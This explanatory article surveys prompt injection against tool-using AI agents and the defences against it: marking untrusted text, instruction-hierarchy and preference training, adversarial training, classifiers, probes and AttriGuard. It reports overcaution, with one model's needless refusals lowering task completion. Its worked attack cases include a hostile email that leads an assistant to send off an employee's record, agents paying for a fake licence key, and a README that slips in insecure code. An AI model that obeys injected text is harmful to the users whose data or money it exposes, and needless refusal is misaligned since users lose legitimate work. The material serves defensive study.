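# Security of tool-using AI systems: defences against prompt injection and unsafe output, and how they are tested and documented

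## How tool-using AI systems work and why hidden instructions can take them over

A tool-using AI system, which developers usually call an agent, is a language model connected to software that carries out the model's requests, such as reading mail, opening web pages, running code or sending messages. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as a system that goes beyond answering to take in its environment, keep state from one turn to the next, plan sequences of actions and change things through tools. An agent that misreads a web page can therefore take a harmful action, such as forwarding somebody's mailbox, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

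Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an instruction from someone with no authority to give it. The text that agents produce can also damage the programs that receive it. Developers defend against both problems at several points, from the model's training to the permissions on each tool, but no known defence stops every attack.

### The agent loop

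Suppose an office assistant has tools to read the inbox, search files, fetch web pages and send email, and an employee asks it to summarise the morning's mail. The developer's software gives the model an input that starts with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, followed by a description of each tool and the employee's request. If the model responds with a tool call, a structured request such as "read inbox, today's messages", the software runs the call and receives a tool result, in this case the text of a dozen emails. The software adds the call and its result to the input and runs the model again. The model may then generate another call, perhaps a file search for a report that one of the emails mentions. The cycle repeats until the model generates an ordinary answer.

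The model never touches the mailbox itself. It writes requests, and the surrounding software executes them with the employee's access rights.

By the second pass, the input contains words from the developer, the employee and everyone who wrote to the employee that morning. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Developers insert markers to show where a tool result begins and ends, and training teaches models to give those markers some weight, but the markers are themselves tokens in the same sequence. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that the security researcher Ariel Fogel sees the root of the problem as the lack of a reliable mechanism to enforce different privileges for the system prompt, the user's query and the content an agent retrieves. An operating system stops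 a program from opening a file it has no right to, but no comparable control prevents a sentence in an email from influencing the model's next tool call.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after the engineer Riley Goodside posted examples of the attack. In these examples GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was told to translate a sentence that contained a competing instruction. The model followed that instruction, even when the developer's part of the prompt warned that the text might contain such a trick. Willison pointed out that companies were building products in the same way, by joining their own instructions to a stranger's text in a single string. Within days, people were manipulating a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which replied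 automatically to posts about remote work, by writing posts that made it say whatever they liked.

In direct injection, the attacker types into the system and overrides the developer's instructions. Indirect injection doesn't require access to the system. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea and showed that an attacker could plant instructions in material that a model would later retrieve while working for someone else. They got Microsoft's Bing Chat to act on text that was invisible to the person viewing the page, and they built test applications on GPT-4 to try further attacks. They also described an assistant that reads email, has access to personal data and can send messages. A hostile email could make it leak the data, or forward the same email to new victims, spreading the attack like a computer worm.

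Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, although the terms are often confused. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get past the model's own content rules, for instance to obtain instructions for a weapon. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as a matter of embarrassing chatbot answers and so leave their own users exposed. The confusion is understandable, since an attacker can use jailbreak phrasing inside an injection and the industry still uses the terms loosely. Google, for example, describes direct injection as a user jailbreaking a chatbot.

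### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an old attack on websites. A careless website pastes whatever a visitor types into a command written in SQL, a database language, and a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then read or delete the database. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database can never execute the text as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader replied that one OpenAI model already had two such slots and that injection through the data slot still worked. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that separating instructions from data was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on current architectures.

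In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because databases treat commands and data differently. A language model has no such built-in distinction and processes all its input by predicting the next token. Training a model to prefer instructions over data, or marking the data as data, makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not change how the model works underneath. David C recommends some of these measures, but thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

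The post offers the "confused deputy" as a better comparison. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with broad privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on that party's behalf. The office assistant fits this description, since a stranger cannot open the employee's files but can write to the assistant, which can open them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He therefore advises designers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the model can call. If the organisation could not accept that risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

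It is still unclear how permanent this weakness is. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer-service worker whom callers constantly try to deceive. OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model would resist such deception better than a person does, which is hard to reconcile with the NCSC's doubts about the architecture. The disagreement matters less for systems in use today, because OpenAI still recommends limiting what agents can do, just as a firm caps the refunds a human worker can grant because some callers will succeed.

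### A hostile email reaches the office assistant

Suppose an attacker sent one of the dozen emails, disguised as a routine follow-up about a staff reorganisation. Further down, the attacker has written that assistants processing this message have clearance to look up an employee's record and send it to an outside address for checking. The employee who asked for the summary may never open the message. The model processes this text along with the rest of the tool result, and may then search the files for the record and call the email tool to send it. Both calls are well formed and within the permissions of the employee who asked for the summary.

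OpenAI published an email of roughly this kind that outside researchers had reported in 2025. It worked against ChatGPT in half of the test runs with one particular user request, a broad instruction to research the day's emails. This rate comes from a single strong example, so it is a poor guide to how often attacks succeed in general. In most of the attempts that OpenAI knows of, ChatGPT refuses because of its safety training.

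Security engineers analyse such a system by listing its sources and sinks. A source is a route by which an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink is an action or output that can do harm. The attacker needs one of each. For the office assistant the list looks like this:

| Tool | As a source | As a sink |
|---|---|---|
| Read inbox | Anyone who knows the address can send a message | No direct harm, but brings private mail into the model's input |
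| Search files | Outsiders may have written shared documents or saved attachments | No direct harm, but brings private files into the model's input |
| Fetch web page | The page's owner, and often its commenters, control the text | The requested web address can carry data to whoever runs the site |
| Send email | None | Can send any text to anyone |

The "fetch web page" tool is a sink, although designers tend to think of it as a way of reading. To fetch a page, the software sends a request to a server, and an attacker who owns the server can read whatever the model writes into the address. The assistant's final answer is also a sink, since it may contain a link that the employee clicks or an image that the mail program loads automatically.

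Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together expose an agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (anything an outsider could have written or altered) and a way to send data out. An attacker can make an agent with all three send private data to someone who should not have it, which is called exfiltration. The office assistant meets all three conditions. Willison's list of affected products includes Microsoft 365 Copilot, the target of the 2025 exploit known as EchoLeak. In almost every case, the vendor blocked the route out but left the model vulnerable to hidden instructions. Users who assemble their own agents do not get even that fix. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, makes it easy to add a tool that completes the trifecta or, as Chu notes, one whose description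 contains hidden instructions.

The trifecta tests for the risk of data theft and should not be used to certify that an agent is safe in general. An agent with no access to private data can still delete files or pay a fraudster if it reads hostile text and has a tool that can do so. Fogel made a similar point in Poireault's report, citing research in which attacks succeeded with only two of the three properties present.

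### How often attackers try this outside laboratories

For three years, most of the evidence came from researchers who attacked products to show that such attacks were possible. In 2026, several groups searched for injections that other people had planted.

The most careful count of injections online comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public web archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They added matches from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so they checked the matches by grouping similar ones and reviewing the unresolved cases individually. Of the 31,206 matches, about half (15,387) were genuine injections. Common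 Crawl accounted for 12,075 of these, on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in every million.

Few of these injections resemble the attack on the office assistant. The largest group, 8,894 injections, is meant to make the model produce garbage or otherwise fail. Thousands more are meant to keep AI companies from reusing the page's content or to expose automated visitors. Site operators planted four fifths of the Common Crawl cases, apparently mostly because scrapers annoyed them. Only 13 injections in the whole collection were meant to extract secrets or the system prompt.

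Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They gave 100 of them to 13 models in four page formats and asked for a summary, once for each combination. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, about 1.6%. The rate rose to 8% for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden. Some of the low rates overstate the models' resistance, because long pages in raw format exceeded their input limits and produced errors instead of summaries. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it. None of the models had tools, so the experiment could not measure how often an agent would have taken a harmful action.

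Google also searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each containing two to three billion pages. It matched known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each candidate and reviewed the remainder by hand. It found pranks, search-engine manipulation, attempts to repel AI visitors and a small number of attempts at theft or destruction, most of which looked like experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute number, so the starting number may have been very small.

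Both scans probably miss the attacks that matter most to an office assistant. Common Crawl contains no private email and little social media, a phrase search misses injections written as polite business prose, and a careful attacker can show the hostile version of a page only to AI agents. Evidence on email is thinner. Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, designed to plant a recommendation in the assistant's long-term memory when somebody clicked the link. Every sender was a real business doing aggressive marketing. In July 2026, *Notes from Underground*, by the email-security company Proofpoint, described criminal forums selling tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections, from about $150 a month. Proofpoint had not yet seen the email technique in regular or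 large-scale use, and its researchers suspect that criminals have little reason to switch while deceiving people is still profitable.

Some attackers have already planted instructions for AI systems in real web content. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documents a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it, though Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which the trick had worked on a deployed reviewer. The security company Zscaler found a fake software manual that instructed coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler then ran its own agent against the page with 26 models, and four made the payment. Although the test was small, it is more informative about agents than thousands of summaries,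 because those four models had a payment tool and used it.

On this evidence, real injections are common enough that an agent browsing widely will encounter them, and most are crude. Google expects them to become more numerous and more sophisticated because agents are becoming more capable and therefore more worth attacking.

### Unsafe output and security posture

Among the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected, 157 were meant to make the model write a destructive command for a database or an operating system. Such a command is harmless until another program executes it, but developers do build programs that execute a model's output. In 2022 Willison was already using GPT-3 to turn plain questions into database queries. Unsafe output is the second half of the security problem, and it can do harm without a tool call. A browser that displays the office assistant's summary as a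 formatted page will load any image the summary refers to, whether or not anyone approved a tool call. A model can also produce unsafe output without an attacker, by writing a faulty command in error.

Hostile text can enter through one tool and do its harm through another, or through the answer itself, so engineers judge the deployed system as a whole. Its security posture is the full set of defences, tests and procedures it relies on, together with its known gaps. The defences include the model's training and also safeguards, which are protections outside the model's weights, such as a program that screens incoming mail or a rule that the employee must approve any message to an outside address. Procedures matter because the work continues after launch. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect injection is not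 a problem that one solves and then moves on from, and David C advises operators to log tool calls and investigate the failed ones, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right. For the office assistant, a full description of the posture would include both the approval rule for messages to outside addresses and any known gap, such as the assistant being able to fetch any web address without asking.

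## Marking untrusted text and training models not to obey it

A developer can mark the hostile email in the office assistant's input so that the model can distinguish it from the employee's request. The model's trainer can also teach it to ignore instructions inside marked text. Marking requires only a change to the prompt, while training requires access to the model's weights. Training has produced larger gains, but persistent attackers still succeed.

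### Marking the email

The simplest mark is a delimiter, a symbol placed before and after the untrusted text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, group it with two stronger methods under the name "spotlighting". In all three, software transforms the text before the model receives it. The system prompt explains the transformation and tells the model never to obey instructions in that text. Suppose the hostile email opens with "Following up on the reorganisation".

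| Method | What the software does | What the model receives | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Adds a symbol at each end of the email | `<<Following up on the reorganisation ...>>` | About 30% |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space with a marker | `Following^up^on^the^reorganisation` | 3.1% |
| Encoding | Converts the whole email to base64, a standard text code | `Rm9sbG93aW5nIHVwIG9uIHRoZSByZW9yZ2FuaXNhdGlvbg==` | 0.0% |

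The last column comes from the Microsoft team's own test, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised 1,000 documents that each contained one injection. About 60% of the injections worked with no defence, and a plain warning in the system prompt barely changed that rate.

Delimiters are the weakest method because an attacker who learns which symbols the developer uses can include them in the untrusted text. Datamarking adds a marker to every word of that text. Hines and colleagues suggest a rare Unicode character, since software can strip it from incoming text before adding its own markers. Encoding leaves none of the words readable, so the model has to decode the text as it works. Encoding only slightly lowered GPT-4's scores on most standard language tests, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores fell sharply. Datamarking did not harm GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance on four such tests.

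These success rates make the method look more effective than it is, because every injection asked the model to reply with a single keyword and nobody revised the attacks after seeing the defence. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested spotlighting on Google's Gemini 2.0 against injections that automated attackers had optimised on the undefended model, and it helped only marginally. A warning placed after the retrieved text, just before the model responds, worked much better, though one attack tuned to that warning extracted a passport number in 10.8% of test conversations. Because the warning told the model not to expose the user's private information, it could also interfere when an employee asked the assistant to send a colleague a phone number.

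### Ranking instructions by their source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, proposed training the model to defer to the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. The ranking, an idea borrowed from the privilege levels of operating systems, puts the developer's system prompt above the user and the user above tool results. If an employee asks only for a summary and an email contains an instruction to send somebody's record elsewhere, the model should not follow that instruction. The researchers trained GPT-3.5, now several generations old, on synthetic examples of such conflicts.

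Others have since refined the ranking. Wu and colleagues gave the tokens from each level their own numerical code, so that the model receives the rank along with the text. Datamarking uses visible characters in a similar way. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out a method for five levels that penalises violations near the top more heavily. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) extends the idea to instructions that appear in images.

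Models trained this way can learn to refuse whenever two instructions might conflict, which scores well but makes them useless. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI designed a training set to avoid such shortcuts. Each example contains a rule in a high-ranking message and a blank lower-ranking message for an automated attacker to fill. Training GPT-5-Mini on these examples raised its average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, with little loss of capability. The model also reached the ceiling of an internal OpenAI test of injections against agents, but that test used a fixed list of attacks.

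### Training on pairs of answers

Academic groups have published their methods in full. StruQ, from the University of California, Berkeley, gives untrusted text its own message type. The employee's request goes into a "user" message and the email into an "input" message, and well-written software prevents anything in the email from ending that message and starting another. An attacker can still type an imitation of the boundary between messages, so the developer also has to train the model on simulated injections.

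StruQ trained the model only on good answers. Its successor, *SecAlign* (2024), adds the bad answer, so that training also steers the model away from complying. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, build each training pair as follows, with no human labelling:

1. Take an ordinary exercise that has an instruction and some data. In one of their examples the instruction asks for a recipe and the data is the word "omelette".
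2. Insert an instruction from an unrelated exercise into the data, here a question about the origins of yoga.
3. Have the model answer the original exercise without the insertion. The omelette recipe becomes the preferred answer.
4. Have the model answer the inserted instruction by itself. The history of yoga becomes the rejected answer.

Both answers are then attached to the same input, the exercise with the insertion in it. For the office assistant, the pair would be a plain summary of the hostile email and a response that sends off the employee's record. Training adjusts the model to minimise a loss called direct preference optimisation (DPO):

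```
L = −log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ]
          − β log[ π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )
```

- `x` is the input with the injection in it, `y_w` the preferred ("winning") answer and `y_l` the rejected ("losing") one.
- `π_θ(y | x)` is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer `y` when given `x`, and `θ` stands for its adjustable weights.
- `π_ref(y | x)` is the same probability from the reference model, a frozen copy from before the training.
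- `β` is a positive constant that controls how far the model may drift from the reference. A smaller value allows more drift.
- `σ` is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and `log` is the natural logarithm.

When training starts, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the summary and divides the probability of the compliant answer by ten, the loss with β = 0.1 falls to about 0.55.

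The original SecAlign recipe always placed its simulated injections at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. This flaw showed up only in larger tests. Chen and colleagues applied the recipe to Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, and tested the result on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent work such as handling email and bank payments. The share of tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%, because the last instruction was often the user's own request and the model returned an empty answer.

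Meta-SecAlign, the corrected recipe, puts about half of the injections at the beginning. It also takes both answers from the model being trained, whereas SecAlign took them from an older model with a different style. The retrained Llama completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks, and a fixed set of injections succeeded in 1.9% of test cases, down from 14.7% without any defence. The rise in completed tasks was specific to this Llama model, which had been prone to repeating tool calls in a loop. In three other models, the completion rate fell by one or two percentage points.

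Stronger attacks undid most of the security gain. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, tested a Meta-SecAlign version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDojo. Fixed injections succeeded in 2.2% of cases. The paper then used a method from *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, in which an automated attacker could revise its injection up to 800 times per case. This attack succeeded in 78.8% of 80 cases, compared with 81.3% for the undefended model.

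### Training against an automated attacker

Adversarial training replaces the fixed list of injections with an opponent that improves. For the office assistant, one round would go like this:

1. An attacking model proposes the text of a hostile email, within limits on what a real outsider could change.
2. The agent works on the employee's request with that email in the inbox.
3. A program or a judging model scores the outcome, for instance by checking whether the agent tried to send the employee's record. The attacker uses the score to revise the email and try again.
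4. The successful emails become training data, together with the response that the agent should have given or a score for resisting.

The developer trains the agent on this data and then runs the attacker against the improved version.

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions. Shi and colleagues generated varied conversations containing private data, such as passport numbers, and used automated attackers to find injections that extracted the data. They then ran the model again with the warning that had worked well on Gemini 2.0, and kept only the responses that ignored the injection and finished the user's task. They trained Gemini on these responses and added reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for its behaviour.

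How well this worked depended on the test. Injections optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded on 92% of prompts with that model and on 18% with Gemini 2.5. Some injections optimised against Gemini 2.5 itself succeeded far more often. The figures below give the share of test conversations in which an attacker's single best injection extracted a passport number.

| How the attacker searches | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 | Email tool, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.5 |
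|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes many variants and drops the weak ones | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| One model writes, another suggests improvements | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Adds random tokens and keeps those that help | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Resistance to random tokens carried over fully to the calendar tool, but resistance to fluent text carried over poorly. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability offset part of the gain, and they found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. Restoring the warning reduced the 94.6% to 6.2%. They saw no loss of general ability, although the score they cite comes from a public chatbot ranking and is weak evidence about work with tools.

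OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar effort for a browser agent. OpenAI trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning and let it test draft attacks in a simulator, which returned the agent's full reasoning and actions. Outside attackers cannot see that reasoning. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox made it send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on successful attacks like this one and released it to all Atlas users, but the paper doesn't report attack success rates before or after the training.

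Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (July 2026) describe a much larger version of this approach in *GPT-Red*. They trained an attacker and several defenders together, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning phase of a production GPT-5 model. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker had often settled on one narrow style of attack. The attacker could change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and received no reward for an injection that broke those limits. The defenders had to resist the injection and finish the user's task, so they could not succeed by refusing everything.

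OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On scenarios from a 2025 public injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded against the new model in under 4% of attempts, and the competition's human-written attacks all failed when replayed. On tasks and domains that OpenAI kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. The gains are large, but they don't show how GPT-5.6 would fare against an unfamiliar attacker who adapts to it, because GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of the test, and the human attacks were written against older models.

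Adversarial training also works on a university budget. In their SecPO experiments, Chen and colleagues used an attacking model to generate injections. For each exercise, it proposed eight injections in each of 30 rounds, and they trained a small Llama model on the best of the 240. This took 18 hours on 16 graphics processors, and they could reuse the same injections to train the larger Qwen model.

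They also fixed a flaw in the DPO loss. DPO computes its reference probabilities, `π_ref`, by running the undefended model on the injected input. That model tends to comply with the injection, so keeping the new model close to it preserves the weakness. An ideal model would respond to the hostile email as the undefended model would if the injection were removed. SecPO therefore computes `π_ref` on the clean input and keeps the rest of the formula the same. In practice, this gives more weight to the examples in which the injection most affected the undefended model.

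Both changes made the model more resistant to attack. In a test on instruction-following exercises, an attacker with 800 attempts per exercise succeeded in 93.7% of cases against the Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen. Training on the stronger injections cut this to 60.9%, and adding the new loss cut it to 13.3%. On AgentDojo, the attacker's success rate fell from 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign to 8.8% against the new model. The new model averaged 89.1% on six tests of ordinary ability, compared with 88.9% for the undefended model. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the results may not apply to agents that reason at length.

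Other models do seem to complete fewer harmless tasks because of their caution. On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents must change their plans according to what they read, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of harmless tasks, compared with 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues attribute much of Claude's low score to needless refusals.

### Why training gives a probability and no guarantee

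A language model assigns some probability to every continuation, so training with the DPO loss makes the rejected answer less likely but not impossible. The training data also covers only a sample of attacks, and an attacker can look for one outside it. Shi and colleagues note that formal guarantees about a model's worst-case behaviour exist only for small models in toy settings.

Repeated attempts make this worse. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an attacker with 800 attempts would get through at least once about 55% of the time. A system with a low attack success rate per attempt can therefore still probably be defeated by a persistent attacker, which matters when reading the success rates in developers' system cards.

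Training makes attacks more expensive. On AgentDojo, SecPO raised the average cost of a successful attack on Qwen from $5.92 to $34.90, which is still low compared with the value of a company's files. Chen and colleagues think their results weaken the view that nobody can rely on a model to be secure, but they recommend using detectors and sandboxes alongside training.

### Using text without obeying it

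An assistant needs to use the content of an email without obeying instructions in it, because an assistant that ignored the email entirely would be safe but useless. For example, if a manager emails to ask for the budget by Friday, the assistant's summary must include the request, but the assistant should not act on it. Training can partly teach models to make this distinction. Chen and colleagues asked models to rewrite commands without carrying them out, and the Meta-SecAlign version of Llama did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original.

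Ignoring instructions in untrusted text is harder when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The agent should follow the notice, but only as far as the user's request extends, and Chen and colleagues consider doing this reliably an open problem. Most of the attacks that still beat their SecPO model exploit this difficulty by presenting the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a project's README file listed an extra piece of insecure code as a requirement for passing the tests, and the agent wrote and ran it. On the benchmark that included this case, the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks, so the user might have noticed nothing wrong.

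Attackers can also succeed without planting instructions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, planted false values in material that agents read, so that the agent would take the action the user wanted but with the attacker's recipient or account number. This worked in 93.1% of 144 cases on undefended Qwen3.6-27B, and in 69.4% with spotlighting. On the older GPT-4o, the rate was 57.6% without spotlighting and 59.7% with it. An email that only states a new bank account for an invoice contains no instruction for the model to ignore. Whether the assistant should use the new account depends on who has the authority to change it, which the text of the email cannot establish.

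## Detectors that screen tool results and proposed tool calls

A detector is a separate program that examines what enters or leaves the model and flags anything that looks wrong. An operator can add one without changing the model's weights. Microsoft (2025) lists detection tools as a separate layer from preventive measures such as spotlighting. In the office assistant, one detector could check the hostile email before it reaches the model, and another could check the model's request to send off the employee's record before it reaches the email tool.

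| | Screening tool results | Screening tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The text of the email, or the model's internal state after processing it | The proposed call and the employee's request, sometimes with the agent's history |
| Computation | A score for how closely the text resembles an injection | A judgement of whether the request justifies the call |
| Threshold | A cut-off score that the developer chooses | Often a yes-or-no answer from a language model, whose instructions set how cautious it is |
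| Response | Block the email, strip out the suspect passage or attach a warning | Block the call or ask the employee to confirm it |

In both places, a stricter threshold catches more attacks and interrupts more honest work.

### Text classifiers

The most common detectors of incoming text are classifiers trained on examples of injections and ordinary text. Prompt Shields, a service in Microsoft's Foundry platform, scans users' messages and tool results. It returns two true-or-false values, which show whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the content. Developers can set it to "block" the content or to "annotate" it, which lets the content through with a flag that their own software has to act on. Microsoft advises developers who get too many false alarms to switch to annotating or to consider exempting trusted sources. Exempting colleagues' email would prevent many false alarms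 for the office assistant, but it would also let through a hostile email that a colleague had forwarded.

Meta's equivalent, Prompt Guard, screens incoming text. Its second version is part of an open-source package, LlamaFirewall. Chennabasappa and Nikolaidis, two of the package's developers, report that Meta uses it in production. Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall* also describes a component that audits the reasoning an agent writes out before acting, to check that it still serves the user's goal, and another that scans the agent's code for insecure patterns.

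*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on AgentDojo, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. With no defence, one of the stronger fixed attacks, which impersonates the user and names the tools to call, succeeded in 32.9% of cases. Prompt Guard cut this to 16.9%, but the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 57.6% to 40.2%. PIGuard, an academic classifier, stopped nearly all the attacks but reduced task completion to 34.8%. PromptArmor, which prompts a general-purpose language model to find and remove injected instructions, did better than either, with 0.7% of attacks succeeding and 54.4% of tasks completed. He, Zhu and colleagues suspect that these attack templates were in recent models' training data, so the result may overstate how well PromptArmor works. All the detectors they tested against revised attacks did worse against them.

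### Rare attacks and false alarms

A detector's accuracy on a balanced test set is a poor guide to how useful its alarms will be. Suppose a service handles a million tool results a day, 1 in 10,000 of them hostile, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless results:

```
hostile results   1,000,000 × 1/10,000  =    100
attacks caught          100 × 0.95      =     95
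false alarms        999,900 × 0.01      =  9,999
genuine share     95 / (95 + 9,999)     ≈   0.9%
```

Five attacks get through, and about one alarm in 106 is genuine. Blocking every flagged result would disrupt nearly 10,000 legitimate tasks a day, and asking users to decide would teach them to dismiss the question. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on only about eight web pages in a million, so the real proportion of hostile material may be lower than in this example.

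A slower second check on only the flagged results can help. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, about 90 attacks and 100 false alarms would remain flagged, but the check would miss five more attacks. Attaching a warning makes more sense than blocking the result when most alarms are false, because the agent can still use the text.

### Probes that read activations

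As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the words. In its simplest form it computes

```
score = σ(w · h + b)
```

where `h` is the list of activations, `w` and `b` are weights learned from labelled examples, and `σ` is the logistic function, as in the DPO loss. The developer then sets a threshold, as for a text classifier. The model computes `h` anyway, so the probe adds little cost.

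Microsoft researchers have studied "task drift", which the company's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* defines as a difference in how a model responds to a task with and without accompanying documents. To look for drift in the office assistant, a developer could record the model's activations after it reads the employee's request and again after it reads the email, then train a probe to recognise changes typical of a switch to a new task. Such a probe might catch an injection with unfamiliar wording if it changed the activations in a familiar way.

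Building a probe requires access to the model's internals. He and colleagues point out that customers of closed models usually lack this access, so a company that rents its model must rely on the provider to build the probe. Like other trained classifiers, a probe can also fail on attacks unlike those in its training data.

### AttriGuard: testing what caused a call

AttriGuard (He et al.) examines what caused a tool call instead of how an email is worded. If an employee asks the assistant to reply to a colleague, that request explains the call to the email tool, but a call that sends off the employee's record depends on text written by an outsider. To test for this dependence, AttriGuard weakens the outsider's text, runs the agent again and checks whether it still proposes the same call.

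The quantity it tries to estimate is the "control effect" of outside text on a call `c`:

```
CE(c) = log p(c | H) − log p(c | H⁰)
```

Here `H` is the agent's history, including the user's request and every tool result, and `H⁰` is the same history with the facts in the tool results intact but their power to direct the agent removed. `p` is the probability that the agent proposes the call. If that probability fell from 0.8 to 0.01, the control effect would be about 4.4, a sign that outside text was driving the call. Nobody can construct a perfect `H⁰`, and commercial models do not expose the necessary probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison:

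1. The agent processes the emails and proposes a call, which AttriGuard holds back.
2. A second language model rewrites the emails to weaken their influence. Level 1 turns anything that resembles program code or a tool call into plain sentences. Level 2 also turns commands into third-person statements, so that "Send me the budget" becomes a report that the sender wants the budget. Level 3 also tones down stated reasons, so that a payment the email calls necessary becomes one it claims is relevant.
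3. The agent runs again on the rewritten emails. AttriGuard keeps the agent's earlier calls exactly as they were, because otherwise small, harmless differences between the two runs would accumulate.
4. AttriGuard blocks the call if the second run contains no call to the same tool, and allows it if the arguments also match. If only the arguments differ, a judging model decides whether the call still serves the user's request.

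After a block, the agent receives an empty result with a warning and continues the task. The agent works from the original emails, and the rewritten ones are used only for the test. When an agent using GPT-4.1-mini ran on the rewritten text alone, completed tasks fell from 70.6% to 61.8%.

None of the four fixed attacks in the main comparison succeeded against AttriGuard at level 2. Level 1 was too weak, letting 12.2% of attacks through in a separate test. He et al. then raised AttriGuard to level 3 and tested it against an automated attacker that had full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts per case. The attacker succeeded in 4 of 61 cases on Gemini and 6 of 61 on Llama 3.3. Allowing 500 attempts per case on Gemini produced no further successes. With AttriGuard, the average task on Gemini took 32 seconds instead of 11.

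All the successful attacks made the agent visit a particular website. The attacker removed anything resembling a command and left only a hint that the site had more information. An agent researching a topic may follow such a hint even after the rewriting, so the call passes the test. Visiting a page is one of the office assistant's sinks, even though it may look harmless.

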